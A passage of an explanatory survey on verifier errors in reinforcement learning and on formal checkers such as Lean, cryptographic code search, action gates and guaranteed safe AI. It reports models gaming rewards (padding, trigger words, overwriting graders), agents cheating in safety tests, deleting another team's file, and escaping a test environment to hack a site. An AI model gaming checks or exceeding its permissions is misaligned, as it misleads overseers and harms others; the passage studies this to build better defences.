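With a perfect checker, the two values would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by

$$J=1-f-m.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the size of the signal, but not its direction. If $f$ is 10% and $m$ is 20%, the signal has 70% of its normal strength. When $J=0$, the rewards carry no information, and when $J$ is negative, they favor wrong answers.

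A model can learn from such a checker even when most accepted answers are wrong. In the earlier example, the model was right 0.1% of the time and $f$ was 1%, so 91% of accepted answers were wrong, but $J$ was still 0.99. Any given wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.01, while a correct one receives 1.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR, and many of the results with random errors fit this formula. In one study, the open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Without flipped rewards, it reached 75.85%. When they flipped the rewards on half of the questions, which makes $J$ zero, the model didn't learn.

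Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the reward flipped on 30% of questions, although learning should only have slowed at $J=0.4$. The direction of the errors can matter too. In a study of code generation at $J=0.3$, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Slower learning also leaves the final model worse if training stops after a fixed number of steps. In one such setup, which also penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points.

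Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the formula. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. The 72.02% result comes from a related Qwen model on the same test, so it may overstate how well models in general tolerate noise.

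### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula based on $J$ fails when some wrong answers are much more likely to pass than others. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain word. On one question, the model answers correctly 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer containing the word 1% of the time. The false-acceptance rate is about 1.1%, so $J$ is about 0.99 and the formula predicts almost no harm. But a wrong answer containing the word gets a reward of 1, just like a correct answer, so training makes both more likely. On questions the model can't solve, it can only get a reward by using the word.

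Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors like this in arithmetic tasks. Rewarding one word cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Rewarding a different word, at the start of the answer, left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. In a third test, the error worked only half the time, and the model didn't exploit it because the extra reward was too small. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy depended on the word's added reward multiplied by how often the model initially used it.

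A feature's starting frequency matters because a model can't learn from a reward it never receives. If a feature appears in one answer in a million and training draws 100,000 answers, the model has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once.

Unplanned errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model served as the judge and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same short phrase, with no answer in it. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

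*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents from Meta, reports a similar failure during training. Its checker compares an agent's actions with a reference solution and uses a language model to judge free text. One agent learned to write messages that the judge accepted even though they contained no useful information. Adding a general check on writing style stopped this. In a set of 450 hand-labeled attempts, 99% of those the improved checker accepted were correct. But the attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the checker would be on a new model trained to pass it.

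Models can also learn to avoid false rejections. One model switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected answers in English.

### Why similar error rates lead to different results

The survey's results make more sense when sorted by whether the model could learn to cause the error.

| Checker error | Could the model exploit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions | No | 72.02% accuracy instead of 75.85% |
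| Every reference answer replaced with one of the model's own mistakes | No | 9.0 points lower accuracy |
| Incomplete unit tests for short programs | It didn't in 800 steps | Training reward 8.37 points higher, held-out accuracy unaffected |
| A certain opening word always passes | Yes | Accuracy stuck at 64.3% |
| A certain word always passes | Yes | 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6% |

With the incomplete tests, the share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow during training. The reward was therefore higher because some wrong programs passed the tests, not because the model's behavior changed. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model's ability, but training did no measurable damage.

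In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible reason why some errors spread and others don't. They trained a tiny neural network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the false-acceptance rate constant and varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

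Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share rose to 16.0% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, the increase was much clearer, at about 66 percentage points.

This happens because all problems share the network's weights. When a wrong answer passes on one problem, it becomes more likely on the others too, and when it fails, it becomes less likely. In a simplified version of the researchers' analysis, a wrong answer becomes more common if the share of problems on which it passes is larger than the model's current pass rate. At a pass rate of 60%, an answer that passes on 80% of problems would become more common, and one that passes on 40% would become less common. When the researchers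 gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect disappeared.

When only some of a checker's errors can be fixed, it matters which ones are fixed. Li and colleagues compared two fixes that removed the same number of false acceptances. Removing the wrong answer shared by all problems led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered wrong answers led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. They suggest that shared errors could also explain why larger studies disagree, since the gaps in unit tests vary from task to task, while a trick such as editing the test file works on every task. Nobody has yet compared the effects of shared and scattered errors in a real language model.

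### An experiment with an exact measure of quality

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which software can calculate how good an answer is, which most training experiments have to estimate. A list of rules allows or blocks a request to use a software tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data, which makes 124,416 possible combinations. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. The software goes through the combinations to find every minimal set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features.

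The true score combines precision $P$, the share of the cited features that belong to a minimal set, with recall $R$, the share of the best-matching minimal set that the explanation cites:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score also includes deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features caused a decision and the explanation names just those three, $F_1$ is 1. If it also names five irrelevant ones, precision falls to 3/8 and $F_1$ to 0.55.

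The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed checker and audited them before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality and measured each checker's selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether each checker's scores were too high or too low on average.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 12 rule lists and tested the trained models on 96 requests from four other lists. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows its score after 150 steps, with two figures where they did two runs.

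| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
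| 15% noise | Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes misjudges which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker was too lenient because naming extra features never lowered the score. In the first run, the model learned to pad its explanations, and its measured reward on the unseen rule lists reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In the second run, the average number of features it cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The recall-only checker also led to padding.

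The outcome-only checker failed differently, because almost every explanation stated the right decision and nearly all answers in a group got the same reward. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random noise weakened the learning signal. At 15% noise per feature, the checker misread at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations.

The coarse and outdated checkers did little or no harm, although their scores were often wrong. GRPO-style training compares answers within a group, so a checker that scores everything too low but ranks the answers correctly still leads training to reinforce the better answers. The outdated checker made the wrong decision on up to 10% of all combinations, depending on which rule it lacked.

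### What the audit could predict

Across the flawed checkers, the loss of true quality compared with exact rewards roughly followed

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The factor $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. In the first sufficiency run, 82 of the 150 steps had differing rewards. With $s=0.208$, the formula gives $1.81\times0.208\times0.55\approx0.21$, and the actual damage was 0.20. That match is less impressive than it looks, because this run was one of those the researchers used to fit the formula.

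The audit needs no trained model, but developers also need a short trial run to estimate $u$. That run would show early on if the model had stopped learning from an outcome-only reward. The language-model judge shows why the audit is useful. At the start of training, the judge's average score was 0.884, while the true average was 0.731, so the researchers expected the model to exploit it. But the judge's low selection error suggested little harm, and training with it worked about as well as training with exact rewards, though the researchers ran only one experiment with a judge.

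Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and eight other configurations, including a second kind of model. The four types of outcome (padding, no learning signal, weakening by noise, and no harm) appeared again. Training with the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and in seven by more than two standard errors. The drops were only 0.017 to 0.096, however, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested five explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. Developers can therefore use this kind of audit to predict the type of failure, but not yet its severity.

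One follow-up suggests that an imperfect checker does more damage to more capable models. Giving a weak model more initial training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the sufficiency checker rose from almost nothing (0.017) to 0.087.

The trained models were also tested on real access policies, where decisions usually depended on only one or two features. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, yet its $F_1$ score of 0.779 was the highest of any model tested. The exact checker had measured quality by $F_1$, so even an exact checker can reward padding if its formula doesn't suit the task.

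### When wrong answers take over

A rising reward can hide a fall in correctness. Suppose 60% of a model's answers pass the checker and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If training raises the pass rate to 80% but 50% of accepted answers are now wrong, the share that is both accepted and correct falls to 40%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group of answers, let $s$ be the direction in which changing the model's weights raises the group's log-probability fastest, with subscripts $H$ for accepted wrong answers, $G$ for correct ones and $N$ for rejected ones. In their simplified model of training, $q$ grows exactly when

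$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones help accepted wrong answers even more. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so wrong answers can spread faster as they become more common.

The results of these simulations depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. In the 30% case, a developer who stopped checking correctness before it began to fall would have seen only improvement.

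Moya and colleagues also prove that developers can't tell from the training record alone whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. Two worlds can have the same model, questions and checker, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the answers and weight updates follow the same pattern, and no program can distinguish the two worlds from this record alone. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

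The proof assumes that developers know nothing else about what makes an answer correct. In practice, a person who sees thousands of empty answers will recognize the problem at once. That judgment is information the proof assumes developers lack, but subtler errors can take much more work to spot.

### Corrections that use outside information

Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the accepted answers and training the model away from the errors found. Because a plain penalty could also suppress correct answers that resemble the wrong ones, they remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the pass rate grows. The pass rate is the sum of accepted errors and accepted correct answers, so if the correction lowers accepted errors, it has to raise accepted correct answers by the same amount.

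To test this, they trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The prompt contained a mostly wrong answer that ended in the right two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them.

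This test was favorable to auditing because the model had one obvious way to cheat, so a partial audit would find many examples of it, and the audit labels were always right. A partial audit could miss a rare error, and having experts audit a quarter of all accepted answers would be expensive in a large training run.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, training alternated between the flawed checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the planted word.

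Another team collected inputs that fooled a language-model judge and retrained the judge on them. In later training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the runs that had collapsed before no longer did. But a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Fixing the checker itself can be more efficient. In one study, fixing the 18 worst sets of unit tests removed about half of the wrong programs that were being rewarded. In another, stricter safeguards around the grading software cut cheating by AI agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their success rate. Methods that correct for a known error rate can recover accuracy lost to random errors, but nobody has tested them against exploitable errors.

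### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

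| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report on the tests, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

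At the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, there is a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent runs. But the rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and everyday work may offer fewer or more opportunities to cheat.

The rate can vary widely even within one company, from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, AISI's researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspect that training methods are responsible.

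All such rates depend on detecting the cheating. Testers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

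## Formal checkers around general AI systems

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. Developers can train and search against this checker for as long as they like, with very little risk that it will accept a false proof. Formal checkers suit grids and proofs because experts can write down exactly what counts as acceptable. AI systems that write software, send emails or spend money often act in situations where nobody can write that down.

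### How a small program checks a huge proof

Programming languages give every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text". In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Suppose $h$ is a proof that $A$ implies $B$, and $a$ is a proof of $A$. Applying $h$ to $a$ gives the expression $h\,a$, which is a proof of $B$. To check this proof, the computer works out the type of each part and confirms that $a$ proves exactly $A$.

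A long proof is an enormous expression built from a small set of logical rules. A program called the kernel applies these rules, and Lean accepts no proof until the kernel has checked it, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The tools and models that produced the expression can be unreliable. If the kernel has no bugs, its false-acceptance rate for the formal statement is zero, and an accepted proof is equally trustworthy however many failed attempts preceded it.

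### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, it amounts to

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\ne 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

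The condition $s\ne1$ excludes the point where the zeta function is infinite. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary one there.

The proof has about 17 million lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking four things:

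1. **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built it and obtained the same export file, which contains only the raw proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** The community wrote a separate file with nothing in it but the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
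4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export file. Because that file can't run any code, nothing malicious in the original sources could interfere.

Also, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

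In a separate check described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran all 175,187 files through the official kernel and the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems through a second one. Neither found an error, and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. This is not a problem because the evidence is the kernels' output rather than the AI's opinion, and anyone can reproduce that output with Rubinstein's published scripts.

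People trusted the result well before they had a full explanation of it. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof, dated November 22, is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide itself doesn't prove.

### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced it with AI assistance and published it in July 2026. It passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof happened to rely on both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers proposed a fix for theirs an hour after someone reported it.

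Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) takes the case as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. Its author knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura provided some evidence that second checkers do help. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. A second checker helps as long as its errors differ from the kernel's, and the same condition limits majority votes among AI judges.

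Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib.

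The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, a language with its own compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. To pass both checkers, a false proof would probably have to trigger errors in both compilers or their supporting software. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But a model can benefit from a bug without deliberately looking for it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on a bug outside the kernel. Lean reported success although the kernel had never checked a complete proof. A checker that replays every finished proof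 through the kernel prevents this.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no positive whole-number solutions for $n\ge3$. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The formal statement is therefore false, and no prover can prove it. Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If its conditions contradict each other, every conclusion follows, and a valid proof may be one line long.

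Lean's arithmetic can also cause mistakes, because dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. The rule $(a-b)+b=a$ fails for the natural numbers $a=2$ and $b=3$, because the left side is $0+3$.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks that measure how well AI models prove theorems in Lean. Their automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible defects, and in 398 cases also produced a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, mostly because its files declared statements as axioms, which a prover could cite without proof. These totals don't give an error rate, because the tools ran on 13 releases of the five benchmarks, so many problems appear more than once, and because most of the uncertified findings are warnings, such as a division without proof that the divisor isn't zero.

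Defects in the statements can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements with certified defects and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected statements and the other solved 2. On ProofNet, where some statements were weaker than intended, corrections lowered the pass rates.

A prover that works through many problems will tend to solve the ones with loopholes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 formal conjectures contain a mistake that makes them easy, and the prover can solve 1% of the other 990. It will report about 20 solutions, half of them to the wrong problem, even though 99% of the statements were right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a real case from a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 because the formal version was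 weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until the trivial proof appeared.

The same gap weakens systems that translate ordinary answers into Lean before proving them. Gupta and Joshi cite one such pipeline in which only 84.5% of accepted answers were correct, although each had a formal proof.

### How people inspect a statement

Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof if a trusted library already contains the definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician has to read a few lines and the library's definition of the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, is harder to check because, according to Xena, a formal version needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have.

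The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If they had left out one of the groups, the statement would be false and a proof impossible. But this reasoning doesn't cover every error, because a definition that accidentally included too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove.

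Readers also have to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, though it never said that the code covered everything. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower corollary.

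Even a valid formal proof of a correctly stated theorem may not confirm the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, differs from the proof in the text. An AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument while trying to get Lean to accept it. The formal theorem is still proved, but a reader can't assume that each step in the paper is correct.

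AI models can help find mismatches, although people have to check the results. In one test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

### Searching for faster code

Some programs have specifications as exact as a theorem. Web browsers use cryptographic code to multiply very large numbers quickly, and a rare mistake could expose secret keys. Fiat Cryptography is a compiler that generates such code, along with a proof that the code computes the right function. All major browsers now use it for parts of their security software. But its first versions produced C code, and ordinary compilers turned that into machine instructions that ran more slowly than the best handwritten ones.

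CryptOpt closes this speed gap by evolutionary search:

1. It starts with a correct program in low-level assembly code.
2. It makes a small random change, such as swapping the order of two instructions.
3. It times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the faster one.
4. After many rounds, a separate checker tests whether the winner still computes the same function as the original.

Tests could cover almost none of the possible inputs, because there are more than $10^{153}$ possible pairs of 255-bit numbers. The checker instead runs both programs with symbols in place of numbers and simplifies the resulting formulas. If one program computes $2x+2y$ and the other $(x+y)+(x+y)$, both formulas reduce to the same expression, so the programs agree on every input.

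No checker can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. The developers avoided this problem by designing the search and the checker together, so that the search makes only the kinds of changes the checker can handle. They also proved the checker correct. The search can therefore be optimized for speed as hard as possible, and if the fastest program it finds fails the check, the system still has the original. For a few algorithms, the programs found this way set speed records on particular processors.

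The equivalence proof covers only the program's output. Code can leak a key through the time it takes to run, so cryptographers need separate rules, such as never letting a secret value determine which instruction runs next.

Larger programs have more properties that someone can forget to specify. kirancodes.me describes how ten AI agents built and proved a Lean version of zlib, a common data compression library. The site's author then used Claude to attack the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes the finding that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code, but the search found two bugs outside the proofs. One was a denial-of-service flaw in behavior nobody had specified, and the other was in the runtime software every Lean program relies on.

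Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers who verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Langley argues that AI changes this, because once the statement is right, it hardly matters who wrote the proof or how. Automating proofs doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove, so a growing share of the work will probably go into specifications.

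### Rules for an agent's actions

AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "delete this file" or "pay this supplier". A rule-based gate reads each request before the software carries it out, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. For payments, the rule might be

$$\text{allow } \mathrm{pay}(r,a)\iff r\in R,\quad a\le 500,\quad T+a\le 2000,$$

where $r$ is the recipient, $a$ the amount in dollars, $R$ the list of approved suppliers, and $T$ what the agent has already paid that day. Without the last condition, the agent could send a hundred payments of \$500. With it, the agent can never pay out more than \$2,000 a day, whatever model is making the requests and however its developers trained it.

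The gate computes its result exactly, much as the software in Arunkumar and colleagues' training experiment could check every combination of its access rules. But the rule doesn't cover whether the company needs the goods, so the agent could spend \$2,000 a day on things nobody requested and pass every check. In Gray Swan's tests, an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. A rule about who may delete files in shared storage would have prevented this only if someone had thought to include a check for other users.

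Many important conditions are not in the request. To enforce "don't send confidential information", the gate has to interpret the text of an email. It would probably use a language model for this, so it would be subject to the model's errors, including ones that an agent could learn to trigger by rephrasing. Requests to run code are also hard to check, because no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will do something forbidden. The gate can reject code it can't analyze, or let it run only in an isolated environment, but both options rule out some useful work.

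Developers can list forbidden actions or permitted ones. A list of forbidden actions fails when an agent does something nobody expected. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament about several such incidents that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. The agents had a task and usually some rules or details about their environment, and they worked alone for hours or days. A list of permitted actions blocks these surprises unless the agent can produce one by combining permitted actions. It also blocks every harmless action that isn't on the list.

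A refusal isn't always a safe fallback either. If an agent has shut down a server for an update and the gate blocks the command to restart it, the refusal causes an outage. Shields for power grids can fail in the same way when doing nothing leaves a line overloaded. Asking a person works when there are few decisions, but an agent that makes 10,000 requests a day and refers 1% of them interrupts someone 100 times a day.

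An agent may also be able to change the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that graded their code. The models' first attempts to do this failed and they went back to solving the tasks, but later attempts succeeded. One small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. In another study in the survey, 13 leading models exploited scripted graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. A grader scores finished work and doesn't block actions, so these figures are only indirect evidence about gates. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents against checkers of this kind.

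### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees from single requests to the effects of an AI system on the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what happens when the AI acts, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. In a probabilistic version, the AI may carry out a plan $\pi$ only if

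$$\Pr_M(\text{the outcome of }\pi\text{ satisfies }S)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\quad\text{for every } M\in\mathcal M.$$

$S$ is the specification, $\delta$ the accepted risk, and $\mathcal M$ a set of possible world models. Because $\mathcal M$ is a set, nobody has to know exactly how the world works, as long as one of the models is correct.

For a power grid, engineers could specify most of this today. $\mathcal M$ might contain the AC equations with every demand pattern in a stated range, and $S$ might contain the limits on lines and voltages. The proof can still be the limiting step, as the loose voltage ceilings for the 793-bus network showed.

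Critics doubt that the approach can address the risks people worry about most. Many of those risks involve human behavior, which has no counterpart to the power-flow equations. If an AI advises a company's managers and the specification forbids manipulating them, $\mathcal M$ would have to predict how each manager would react to what the AI says. A model fitted to past conversations could fail as soon as the AI says something new, and a strongly optimized AI is more likely than a person to find arguments outside the data. If $\mathcal M$ instead allows every possible reaction, almost any advice could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject almost all of it.

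Open environments raise a similar problem. A proof about a robot or a laboratory relies on assumptions about every object within reach, and these can become false if a stranger walks in or replaces a part. Small errors in the world model also add up, as explained earlier, so a proof about a long task justifies less confidence than a proof about a short one.

Supporters of the approach reply that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use require. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesizer never makes a listed pathogen requires modeling only the sequences customers order, not their intentions. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens during operation and switch to a simple backup system when the two diverge. AI could do much of the modeling and proving, too. Con-leche went from a new idea to a checker for the Riemann proof within a few months,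 when a similar project had already been under way for years.

These replies are convincing for narrow uses, but they leave the objection about general assistants mostly unanswered. Engineers can describe the one channel that connects a DNA-ordering AI to the outside world. An assistant that talks to people all day isn't limited to one channel, and a backup system can't take back advice that a manager has already followed.

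AI-written world models also need more human review than AI-written proofs. Mathematicians sometimes notice a wrong definition because it makes a known theorem impossible to prove, but a wrong model of how people respond to advice may simply lead to a proof that harmful advice is safe.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI program, whose first director was Dalrymple. The program set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. Its suggested uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Energy networks are a natural place to start because operators already have equations, limits and emergency procedures. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes teams working on formal verification, related mathematics and the social side of deployment, and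 it lists funding as open.

### Four conditions compared

A checker best protects against a strongly optimized proposer when the specification is complete, the model is accurate, rejecting a proposal leads to a safe outcome, and the proposer can't affect the checker.

| | Complete specification? | Accurate model? | Safe fallback? | Can the proposer affect the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | For electrical limits, yes, but many checks omit outages and stability | Yes with the full AC equations, less so for demand and faults | Sometimes, if engineers prepare one in advance | Rarely, though a bad proposal can make some solvers fail |
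| Mathematical proofs | Yes, if the formal statement matches the intended one | No physical model needed | Yes, the problem stays open | Only through software bugs or by supplying the definitions |
| Cryptographic code | Yes for outputs, with separate rules for timing | Yes, since manufacturers document each instruction | Yes, the original program | No, it only hands over a finished program |
| AI agents | Only for narrow actions such as payments | Poor wherever people's reactions matter | Often, but not in the middle of a task | Yes, if it can edit rules or records, or persuade a reviewer |

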